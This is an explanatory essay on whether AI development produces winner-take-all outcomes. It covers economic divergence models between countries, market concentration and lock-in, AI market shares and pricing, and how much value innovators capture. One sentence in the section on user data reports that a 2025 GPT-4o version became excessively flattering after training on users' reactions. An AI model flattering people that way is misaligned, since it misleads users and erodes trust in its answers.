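The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts for 3 to 24 months and then fades. In the first equation, ax is the effect of the technology gap on itself. If followers copy quickly, a is negative and the gap tends to close. If better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to outweigh the copying, a is positive. The β term represents learning from use, since a country that runs more AI gets more data and experience to improve it with. A country learns only from the AI it runs, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap.

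In the second equation, b is negative because followers gradually adopt AI too. The term ρx reflects that better AI is worth using more widely, and τ slows deployment when deployment outpaces the hardware. In the third equation, c is negative because followers build their own data centres. The parameter μ measures how much of its extra income the leader invests in hardware.

When hardware is plentiful, a lead shrinks after the head start ends if a + b is negative and ab is greater than βρ. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20 percent a year on their own. Then ab is 0.04, and the lead grows if βρ is greater than that. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and two equal gaps shrink by 10 percent a year. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the same gaps grow by 10 percent a year, although each would close on its own. Sytsma calls this feedback between the gaps the development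 flywheel.

Growth of 10 percent a year in the gap is faster than it sounds, because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's wealth and the follower's. A leader that starts out twice as rich as the follower is four times as rich after seven years, 16 times as rich after 14 and more than 250 times as rich after 21.

A shortage of hardware stops the flywheel, but it can start another loop. The leader's higher income buys more hardware, which lets it run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. If investment responds quickly to income, the lead then grows when βμ exceeds a(c + μ). With a and c both at −0.2 and β at 1 (the highest value Sytsma considers), μ must be above 0.033, or roughly 3.3 percent of national income spent on AI infrastructure each year. Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.3 percent, close to the world's spending on cloud infrastructure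 in 2025, to 10 percent, a wartime effort. The loop therefore needs far more investment than the bottom of that range, unless followers are slower to catch up.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different parameters, dividing the runs equally among four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment. In 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the group, the lead tended to disappear. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader was at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the two start equally rich, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead. The remaining runs also technically diverged, but the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years.

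A longer head start hardly changed how often a lead grew, but it made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a two-year head start. Slower investment delayed the divergence.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive a, meaning research feedback was strong enough to widen the technology gap. These runs took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and the other 82 took 14.5. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of those 82, and the flywheel drove two. The flywheel fails mostly because deployment runs out of hardware. Sytsma attributes its rarity to the narrow conditions it needs, but if β and ρ can each be anything from 0 to 1, their product exceeds the threshold of 0.04 in 83 percent of cases.

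Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and hardware accumulation, for example through controls on chips and other supplies. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI in other markets. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20, among runs where the gap would otherwise have reached that size.

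| Policy | Strength | With research feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In runs with research feedback, earlier action worked better, and strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. This is less clear in runs without research feedback, where strong denial worked almost as well after some delay, and tripling the strength of denial raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent. That result rests on only about 80 runs.

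Late intervention fails against research feedback partly because the simulated policies are small. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06, but *a* can be as high as 0.5, so the policy turns *a* negative in only about an eighth of the cases where it was positive. The simulations show that modest intervention fails against strong feedback, but they don't establish how strongly a government could intervene.

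### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma chose wide ranges for the parameters because nobody knows their true values, and drew every value in a range with equal probability. The range for a runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so five-eighths of the draws were positive. When a is positive and b is negative, ab is negative and can't exceed βρ, so the lead grows whatever the other feedbacks are. Choosing this range therefore ensured that most runs would diverge. If the range had been −0.5 to 0.3, most draws of a would have been negative.

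We can partly correct for this. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had a positive a, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, which is about 5 percent. If research feedback has a probability p of being strong enough to widen the technology gap, the chance of a hundredfold income gap is therefore roughly

0.78p + 0.05(1 − p).

Someone who puts p at 10 percent should give a hundredfold gap about a 12 percent chance, and someone who puts p at 50 percent should give it about 42 percent. These figures also depend on the ranges for the other parameters, but they show how much the headline result depends on the assumption about p.

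The top of the range for *a* is also questionable. Sytsma starts with software that improves by 1.4 log units a year and assumes that automation quadruples that rate. Half of this improvement counts towards the technology gap, and a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after copying. The result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. But this measures how much faster the leader improves than the follower, which would add 0.5 to the gap every year. In the equation, *a* multiplies the gap, so the amount added each year grows with the gap and is 0.5 only when the gap is 1.

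This matters because the equations are linear, so the feedback and the copying never change in strength. With a at 0.5, a technology that starts 10 percent better would, after 20 years, be better by a factor with more than 900 digits, which is impossible for any real technology. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. The linear equations are more reliable for predicting whether a small lead starts to grow than how large it becomes.

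The model also leaves out alliances, trade in goods and the possibility that people lose control of their AI systems. Given Davidson's argument, leaving out trade matters especially, because trade is one of the main ways a follower benefits from the leader's growth.

Finally, the model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so each additional AI worker adds as much labour as the one before. Suppose the leader runs AI equivalent to nine workers for every person, and the follower runs the equivalent of one. The leader then has ten workers per person and the follower has two, a fivefold difference. Sytsma allows for imperfect substitutes in an appendix and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. If the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can take a person's place, is 2, the difference in effective labour falls only to fourfold.

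The leader's advantage falls much further if people remain essential to most work. With an elasticity of 0.5, which is below the range the appendix considers, the same formula makes the leader's effective labour only 1.8 times the follower's. No amount of additional AI could raise this ratio above two, because the leader's supply of people would limit its effective labour.

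## How one supplier comes to hold a market

A firm can win a race for profit by coming to supply nearly all of one market, even if it doesn't outgrow any economy. Economists usually explain such markets by increasing returns, which means that the product gets cheaper or more valuable as more people buy it, so the largest supplier can offer the best deal and grow larger still. Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that one of several such firms should end up with the whole market, but he could not work out which. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, he guessed it would be "whatever firm first gets a good start".

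*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes four forces that gave a few digital platforms control of their markets in the 2000s. Large fixed costs favour the supplier that can spread them over the most customers. Network effects make a product more valuable to each user when others use it too, as with a telephone. A supplier can also learn from its users' data, and users tend to stay with their current supplier because switching takes effort.

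### How many firms a market can pay for

Take a market in which buyers spend a total of S whatever the price, each unit costs c to make, and n identical firms each decide how much to sell. Once every firm has chosen its best quantity given what the others sell, the price is

cn/(n − 1).

With three firms, this is 1.5 times the cost of a unit. Each firm keeps a fraction 1/n of its revenue as margin, and its revenue is S/n, so it earns S/n² before paying its fixed cost, F. Firms enter until the next one could not cover F, which leaves about

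n = √(S/F).

If buyers spend $100 billion a year and each firm has fixed costs of $10 billion a year, the formula gives 3.2, so three firms survive. Each earns about $11 billion a year before fixed costs. A fourth firm would cut that to about $6 billion each, so all four would lose money. Because of the square root, spending has to quadruple for the number of firms to double.

Fewer firms survive when they compete on price. Two firms that sell identical products will undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, c, and neither recovers its fixed cost. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory large enough to supply the whole world. Nobody has much reason to build a second, so the threat of a price war can leave a market with one supplier.

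The formula also takes F as given. The economist John Sutton (1991), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, pointed out that firms in many industries choose it, because they win customers by spending more on research or advertising. When such a market grows, each firm finds it worth spending more, and the higher cost keeps new firms out. In Sutton's version of the model, buyers compare quality with price, and improving quality by 1 percent raises fixed costs by β percent. In a large market, the number of firms settles where

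2(n − 1)²/n = β.

Since S does not appear in this equation, the number of firms does not rise as the market grows. If β is about 2.7, a $100 billion market has three firms that each spend $11 billion, and a $1 trillion market also has three, each spending $111 billion. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, larger markets could support many small producers. In heavily advertised industries such as soft drinks, a few firms dominated even the largest markets.

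### How early chance can decide

Fixed costs limit how many firms survive but do not determine which ones. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how luck can determine the survivor. In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses one of two new technologies, A or B, and keeps it. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it.

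Suppose A-fans value A at 10 and B at 7.5, B-fans do the opposite, and each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value for every later buyer. The table shows the first eight buyers in one possible order.

| Buyer | Type | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B-fan | 7.5 | 10 | B | −1 |
| 2 | A-fan | 10 | 8.5 | A | 0 |
| 3 | A-fan | 11 | 8.5 | A | 1 |
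| 4 | A-fan | 12 | 8.5 | A | 2 |
| 5 | B-fan | 10.5 | 11 | B | 1 |
| 6 | A-fan | 13 | 9.5 | A | 2 |
| 7 | A-fan | 14 | 9.5 | A | 3 |
| 8 | B-fan | 12.5 | 12 | A | 4 |

Buyer 8 has the same tastes as buyer 5 but chooses A, because A's lead now outweighs a B-fan's natural preference of 2.5. From then on everybody chooses A. If B had reached a lead of three first, everybody would have chosen B. The two outcomes are equally likely, and it takes nine buyers on average for one product to reach that lead. If each adopter added only 0.1, the decisive lead would be 26, and reaching it would take 676 buyers on average.

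A technology's odds improve when its fans prefer it strongly. If A-fans preferred A by 7.5 instead of 2.5, B would need a lead of eight to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only three to win over B-fans. A would then win 73 percent of the time, although it has no more fans than B.

A small subsidy cannot reverse the outcome once the market has tipped. When A is 13 adopters ahead, a B-fan needs a subsidy of more than 10.5 to choose B, and the amount needed rises with every sale. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the working paper behind the article, lists this as one of four properties of such markets. The others are that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand, small early events decide the winner, and the winner may be the worse technology.

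The worse technology can win even without bad luck. If every buyer initially values A at 10 and B at 5, and each adopter adds 1 to A's value or 2 to B's, the first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, but would have gotten 25 from B if the first ten had chosen it.

The market in this model can also stay open. If adoption can never add more than 2 to a technology's value, it cannot outweigh a preference of 2.5, so B-fans keep buying B and the two technologies share the market. Lock-in therefore requires the benefits of popularity to keep growing until they exceed the differences in taste.

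### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur's working paper describes the QWERTY keyboard as "manifestly inefficient for modern touch-typing". Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typebars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, and typists learned QWERTY because employers had the machines. The economic historian Paul David (1985) made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. He cited US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

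Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found the Navy's study badly designed, and noted that August Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, was then a Navy expert on such studies. In a more careful experiment for the US government in 1956, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak keyboards to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. Later research on keyboard design found that Dvorak had an advantage of only a few percent. QWERTY had also beaten many rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s.

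Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right about the keyboard, but a bad example does not refute Arthur's mechanism. Their better argument concerns ownership. Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, but an owner of B in the last example could pay the first three buyers 5, 3 and 1 to choose it. B would then win without further help, so the owner could secure the whole market for about 9. Waiting until A had ten adopters would raise the cost to about 64. A much better technology should therefore usually win if its owner has money and acts early. Arthur's mechanism is most likely to let the worse technology win when the difference is small or nobody can profit from correcting the mistake.

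The same dispute surrounds video recorders. IIASA, the institute where Arthur wrote his paper, describes Sony's Betamax as technologically better than VHS, which won. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that early VHS tapes ran for two hours and Betamax tapes for one, so only VHS could record a whole film. Betamax lost despite going on sale in 1975, a year before VHS.

Every typewriter manufacturer could use the QWERTY layout, so its victory did not give any one firm the market. A technology can win completely and still have many suppliers if their products are compatible. The transformer won in much the same way, since all the main AI developers use it. Compatibility also makes switching easier. DeepSeek, for example, accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can try its models without rewriting much software.

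### When users' data protects a leader

Many people expected data to help AI companies attract users, as friends do for a social network. More users would generate more data, which would improve the model and attract more users. In *Who will provide AI to the world?*, Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues say this requires a system that learns from its users and improves quickly enough to attract more of them. In 2023 they thought AI models did not yet meet these conditions but soon might.

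*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) distinguishes learning across users from learning about one user. Google Maps learns across users when it uses one driver's speed to estimate traffic for other drivers. A smart thermostat learns the preferences of its own household, which makes a rival's thermostat less attractive to that household but not to the neighbours. When a product does both, customers have a reason to choose whatever they expect others to choose, even if the product is free and they could leave at any time. Hagiu and Wright suspect that Google's search engine benefits from this.

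A firm with more data can still lose the market to a rival. In one model, the outcome depends on how much each firm can eventually gain from data. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth 15 to customers and can't improve further, while an entrant's is worth 12 and improves by 1 with each period of use until it reaches 16. To attract customers, the entrant has to sell below cost by 3, then 2, then 1. It breaks even in the fourth period and earns 1 in every later period. If it values money in each period at 90 percent of the same amount one period earlier, the later profits are worth 6.6 today and the discounts cost 5.6, so the entrant takes the market. At 80 percent, the profits are worth only 2.0 and the discounts cost 5.2, so the incumbent stays.

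User data has so far given AI developers only a modest advantage. Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of improvement. Goldstein and Salib argue that it became even less important once developers began to train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which engineers can create without any users. Training too much on users' reactions can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) also conclude in *Contested Ground* that the forces behind the dominance of search engines and social networks are largely absent from AI. Three of them have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases, so they are not disinterested, but writers who worry more about monopoly give much the same reasons.

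Learning about one user may matter more in future. An assistant that remembers years of a company's projects would be hard to replace, and Asoni and colleagues concede that personalised products could bring the old forces back. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which customers learn too. A business that adapts one developer's model to its needs gains experience that makes the next adaptation cheaper, which gives it a reason to stay with that developer.

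### Fixed costs in AI

Training an AI model is expensive, but answering one more question with it costs very little. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power for training Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. AI models also have large economies of scope, because one model can edit text, check software and plan holidays. A developer that serves only programmers has to recover its whole training cost from them, while a general supplier can spread that cost over many kinds of customers.

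Spending on computing power for the largest training runs has roughly tripled every year. If the market stayed the same size, the number of firms would fall by about 43 percent a year under the formula. But the market has grown too, and Korinek and Vipra do not know whether spending or the market will grow faster.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed costs are small relative to the market. They compare a speculative $1 billion for training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. This is a good argument against a monopoly, but not against a market with very few firms. With S at $13 billion and F at $1 billion, the formula gives 3.6 firms. Doubling S to include OpenAI's rivals gives about five. The training cost also excludes the experiments before the final run, and if those bring F to $5 billion, the formula gives only two firms.

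Goldstein and Salib's stronger argument is that a developer can avoid most of the fixed cost by arriving a little later. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek later reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a far better model. DeepSeek's figure omits earlier research, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability does fall quickly. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway whose cost halves every eight months, so that a competitor could soon lay a second line cheaply and undercut the first.

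In effect there are two markets. Many firms can afford to sell last year's abilities, and they push the price of those abilities towards cost. Only a few can afford to sell the newest abilities, and they compete largely by raising F, as in Sutton's model. A larger market would then lead to larger training runs rather than more leading developers. These few can charge more when more customers need what last year's models cannot do.

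### Shares, prices and switching

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models served most of the market. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce, OpenAI took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft, which sold the same models, took 30 percent, and Google took 7 percent. Less than a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

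OpenAI has since lost its lead among American businesses. Among companies that pay their bills through Ramp, a corporate card provider, Anthropic overtook it in May 2026 with a market share of 41 percent to OpenAI's 39 (Begeek, *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels*, 2026). By August OpenAI was catching up again (Kitson, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, 2026). Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 US businesses but excludes consumers and foreign firms (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026), so these are not shares of the world market. They do show that a large lead in customers can disappear within three years.

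Evidence from the rest of the market also points to turnover. The OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model typically keeps that position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" because entry costs so much.

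AI prices have fallen steeply, though estimates of the fall depend heavily on the method. The OECD's quality-adjusted index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. Customers' bills may not shrink as much, because AI agents use far more text per task than chatbots do.

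Most customers have not moved to the cheapest adequate model, as they would if suppliers competed only on price. An earlier version of the same research, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of equal measured intelligence but handled less than 30 percent of the text. Some customers may be paying for reliability or a familiar name, and others may not have bothered to switch. Tastes also differ. Caoui (2025) used blind comparisons of AI answers to estimate people's preferences and found that they disagree mostly about style, such as length, tone and formatting. In Arthur's terms, the market has A-fans and B-fans, and nothing has yet been strong enough to make either group switch.

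It is less clear how many customers use several suppliers at once, which economists call multi-homing. Multi-homing weakens tipping, because a customer who already pays two suppliers can shift work between them without leaving either. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that it was common among applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models. New models there also reached a stable level of use within weeks. But people who come to OpenRouter probably want to switch. When Demirer and colleagues added data from Microsoft's cloud service, they found that more firms were trying several models, but most still did the bulk of their work with one. The businesses in Ramp's data seem to change their main supplier fairly readily, without using several equally.

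The market for AI models therefore looks like an oligopoly at the frontier, where the lead changes hands often, with something close to a price war just behind it. The supply of chips is much closer to a monopoly, since Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for AI processors in 2023.

The oligopoly could still shrink. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, see strong competition now but warn of an "ecosystem frozen by a handful of players". Korinek and Vipra point out that digital platforms also went through years of market entry and heavy losses before most competitors gave up and the survivors raised prices. Research feedback could speed up this consolidation if the leader's own models helped it extend its lead.

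A slowdown in customers' spending could have the same effect without any change in the technology. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that businesses in Ramp's data spent a record amount on AI in October 2026, but only 1.65 percent more than in September, a pace of about 22 percent a year. One month of American data is a weak basis for a forecast, but if the whole market grew that slowly while fixed costs kept tripling, the formula implies that the number of leading developers would fall from five to three within a year. Price cuts would not prevent this, because Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent cut raises use by only slightly more than 10 percent in the short run, leaving total spending almost unchanged.

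## How much of a technology's value its developer keeps

A firm can win an entire market and still earn little from it. Suppose a new machine saves its buyer $100 worth of labour and costs $10 to make. If only the inventor can make it, the inventor can charge $90, so the buyer gains $10 and the inventor $80. If a rival copies the machine, competition may push the price down to $12, so the buyer gains $88 and the maker $2. But if both makers need a part that only one company can supply, that company can raise the price of the part until the machine sells for $90 again. Nearly all of the $80 then goes to the supplier, even though it didn't invent the machine.

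### The 2 percent estimate

Across the economy as a whole, innovators seem to keep very little. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that they kept about 2.2 percent of the value that new technology created in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He inferred this from prices and profits. When higher productivity cuts costs, the part of the saving that innovators keep raises profits, and the rest lowers prices.

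Prices fell almost as fast as costs. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefit at first, and judged that this share then shrank by about 20 percent a year. To see how these figures produce such a low total, suppose that an innovation saves society the same amount every year for ever, and that the discount rate is 9 percent. The innovator's share of the total value is then

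0.07 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) ≈ 0.022.

This average is weak evidence about the extreme case that matters in a winner-take-all race. If developers kept all the value of innovations that made up 1 percent of the total, and 1.2 percent of the value of the rest, the average would still be 2.2 percent. A small share can also be a large sum. If AI added $10 trillion a year to world output, 2.2 percent of that would be $220 billion.

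Nordhaus also compared innovators with their customers, not the first developer of a technology with the second. A race is winner-take-all if one developer gets everything that developers keep, however much their customers gain. When developers keep little of a technology's value, the prize is smaller, but it isn't necessarily divided more evenly among them.

### Teece's questions

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), later revised as *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece offered a series of questions for predicting who profits from a particular innovation.

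1. **Can rivals copy the innovation easily?** The answer depends on patents, on secrecy and on how much of the know-how is tacit. The recipe for Coca-Cola syrup is hard to copy, whereas anyone can use the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best way to allocate resources. An innovator whose work is hard to copy will probably profit, and has time to correct a bad design.
2. **If copying is easy, has the market settled on a standard design?** Until it does, a follower may produce the version that everyone adopts. The British company de Havilland put a jet airliner, the Comet, into service before Boeing did, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws and Boeing's design became the standard.
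3. **What else does a seller need, and who owns it?** Teece calls these things complementary assets. They include factories, sales networks, repair services and compatible products. Many companies own equipment that can make running shoes, so none of them can demand much from a shoe designer. A company that controls the only suitable factory or sales network can demand a great deal.
4. **Can the innovator build or buy the scarce assets before its rivals do?** This takes money and time, and easy copying leaves little time. An innovator that fails here may lose most of the profit to imitators or to the owners of the assets, even if it makes no mistakes.

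Innovators can do well when copying is hard, as in the oil and chemical industries. Many processes there depend on a catalyst, and a customer who analyses the catalyst still can't work out how to make it. The inventor can therefore license the process without owning a plant, and can stop supplying the catalyst to anyone who breaks the agreement.

The framework explains past outcomes more easily than it predicts new ones, because it is often unclear in advance which asset will become scarce. One of Teece's main examples is IBM's personal computer of 1981, an ordinary machine built from standard parts. IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and it published technical details so that other companies would write software for the machine. Teece thought IBM's return must have been attractive even after other firms began selling compatible computers. But the scarce parts turned out to be Microsoft's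 operating system and Intel's processors, which every maker of compatible machines also needed. Microsoft and Intel grew very rich, while IBM sold its personal computer business to Lenovo in 2005.

### What happened to pioneers

The first firm to arrive may be able to secure scarce assets before anyone else wants them. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, listed this as one of three sources of advantage for a pioneer, along with a lead in technology, which may come from patents or experience, and the cost to customers of switching to a later brand. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects. Pioneers also have a disadvantage, because they pay to teach customers about the product and to find out which designs work, and followers learn from both without paying.

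Studies in the 1980s seemed to show much larger advantages for pioneers. According to *First to Market, First to Fail?* in MIT Sloan Management Review, pioneers in one widely used database had an average market share of about 30 percent, compared with 19 percent for early followers and 13 percent for late entrants. But the database covered only firms that still existed and relied on their own accounts of their history. Fifty-two percent of the businesses in it called themselves pioneers.

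Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided both problems by reading what people had written while each market was young. Articles from the 1960s, for example, praise the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", meaning Howard Johnson's, which has since disappeared, and not McDonald's. Golder and Tellis used hundreds of articles and books to identify the first firm to sell each of 36 types of product, from sewing machines to video games. They also identified the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

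| | Pioneers in earlier surveys | Pioneers in Golder and Tellis | Early leaders in Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Failure rate | Failed firms left out | 47% | 8% |
| Still the market leader | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

The surviving pioneers had an average share of 19 percent, so leaving out the failures accounts for about half of the difference between 30 and 10 percent. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to firms that wrongly described themselves as pioneers. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in markets that began after the Second World War.

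The table compares early leaders, which are by definition firms that succeeded, with pioneers, which Golder and Tellis picked out before knowing how they would do. Dozens of other followers may have entered each market at about the same time as the early leader and failed, so the table doesn't show that a firm should plan to arrive 13 years late.

The results also depend on how broadly researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because about 30 companies were already making copying machines when it introduced its own in 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper, which they consider a separate market. Their objection is reasonable, given how different Xerox's machine was. But Golder and Tellis reply that if researchers can define markets as narrowly as they like, they can call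 every leader the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against the advantage of being first.

Market share is also an imperfect measure of profit. Golder and Tellis count a brand as a failure if it disappears, even if its owner made good money for years or sold it at a high price. Few studies measure profit directly. Lieberman and Montgomery describe one that found pioneers more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their costs were higher. Lieberman, who has followed this research for four decades, said in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

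How well pioneers do varies with the technology. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examined 36 types of product and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality than variety. AI models improve quickly and businesses buy them largely for their quality, so on this evidence a pioneer in AI should be easy to overtake. OpenAI has lost its early lead among American businesses, which fits that pattern.

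### Five inventions compared

A handful of famous inventions can't show how often pioneers profit, but they do show what decided the outcome in each case.

| Technology | Who was first | Who profited most | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient steam engine | James Watt, patent of 1769 | Watt and his partner until 1800, then users | A strong patent, which expired early in the technology's life |
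| Aeroplane | Wright brothers, 1903 | Other manufacturers | Rivals improved the design during the patent dispute |
| CT scanner | EMI, early 1970s | General Electric | Sales and service to hospitals |
| Web search | Several firms by 1995 | Google, founded in 1998 | Better results, paid for by advertising |
| Telephone | Alexander Graham Bell, 1876 | Bell's company | Patents, then control of long-distance lines |

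Watt's steam engine burned far less coal than the older type. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, usually charged mine owners a third of what it saved them on fuel, about 15 times the average share that Nordhaus found. But their patent expired in 1800, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam contributed little to British economic growth before 1830. Watt therefore kept a large share of the early value, but most of the value came after the patent expired.

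The Wright brothers also had a strong patent on their method of controlling an aeroplane in flight. While they spent years suing competitors, European manufacturers overtook them. Wilbur died in 1912 and Orville sold the company in 1915. In 1917 the US government, which needed aircraft for the war, pressed manufacturers to share their patents for a modest fee. An owner whose patent is upheld in court can still lose the market if the technology advances beyond it or the government needs the technology badly enough.

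The British company EMI invented the CT scanner, which combines many X-rays into a picture of a slice through the body, and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and maintenance, which EMI wasn't equipped to provide, and competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976 and soon led the market. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company took over EMI, whose scanner business had collapsed. Teece thinks EMI could have avoided this by partnering with an experienced company such as Siemens.

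Google entered web search after several other companies, and one of them, Excite, reportedly turned down a chance to buy it for less than $1 million in 1999. Google went on to make one of the largest fortunes in business, but it still has to pay the owner of a scarce asset. In 2022, it paid Apple $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's web browser, according to documents from a US antitrust case.

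Bell's company is one of the few pioneers that kept their market for generations, but it needed more than being first. Golder and Tellis note that it became dominant only after it settled a patent dispute with the telegraph company Western Union by agreeing to pay 20 percent of its revenue for 17 years. When the main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent telephone companies formed, and by 1907 they served about half of American telephones. Bell's company regained its position by buying many of them and by refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines.

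### AI developers and their suppliers

Judged by Teece's questions, AI developers are in a weak position. Followers reproduce most advances within months, nearly all developers use the same basic design, and other companies own the scarcest complementary asset, the supply of advanced chips. One would expect much of the value to go to customers and chip suppliers.

Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this, although they don't prove it. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026), 1,127 percent more than a year earlier (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). Yet it made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, after a profit in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing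 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The net loss was $23.291 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares, so it reveals little about the business.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. EconoTimes adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing.

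Chip suppliers keep far more of what they earn. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia made a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57 billion, a margin of 56 percent. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had an operating margin of about 51 percent in the quarter to September 2025. These figures are a year older than Anthropic's, and Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, so only part of its spending reaches Nvidia. But one would expect this contrast when many developers compete for something that few companies can make.

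Nvidia's success also counts against one of Teece's forecasts. In the 1980s he doubted that American companies could prosper for long by designing products and leaving the manufacturing to firms in countries such as Taiwan, because the manufacturers would take most of the profit. Nvidia designs chips and has TSMC make them, yet it keeps a larger share of its revenue as profit than TSMC does. Teece's framework can still explain this, because rivals have found Nvidia's chips and software very hard to copy. The result suggests that a company can prosper by owning one scarce asset, even if other firms own the rest.

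An AI developer can report losses even when each of its models is profitable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the example in 2025 of a developer that spends $100 million on training a model and earns $200 million from it the following year. In that second year it also spends $1 billion on a successor, which will earn $2 billion. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the developer loses $800 million in the second year. This argument requires each model to earn back its cost before a competitor sells an equally good one. It is also less reassuring if revenue stops growing so quickly after the developer has committed to a much more expensive successor.

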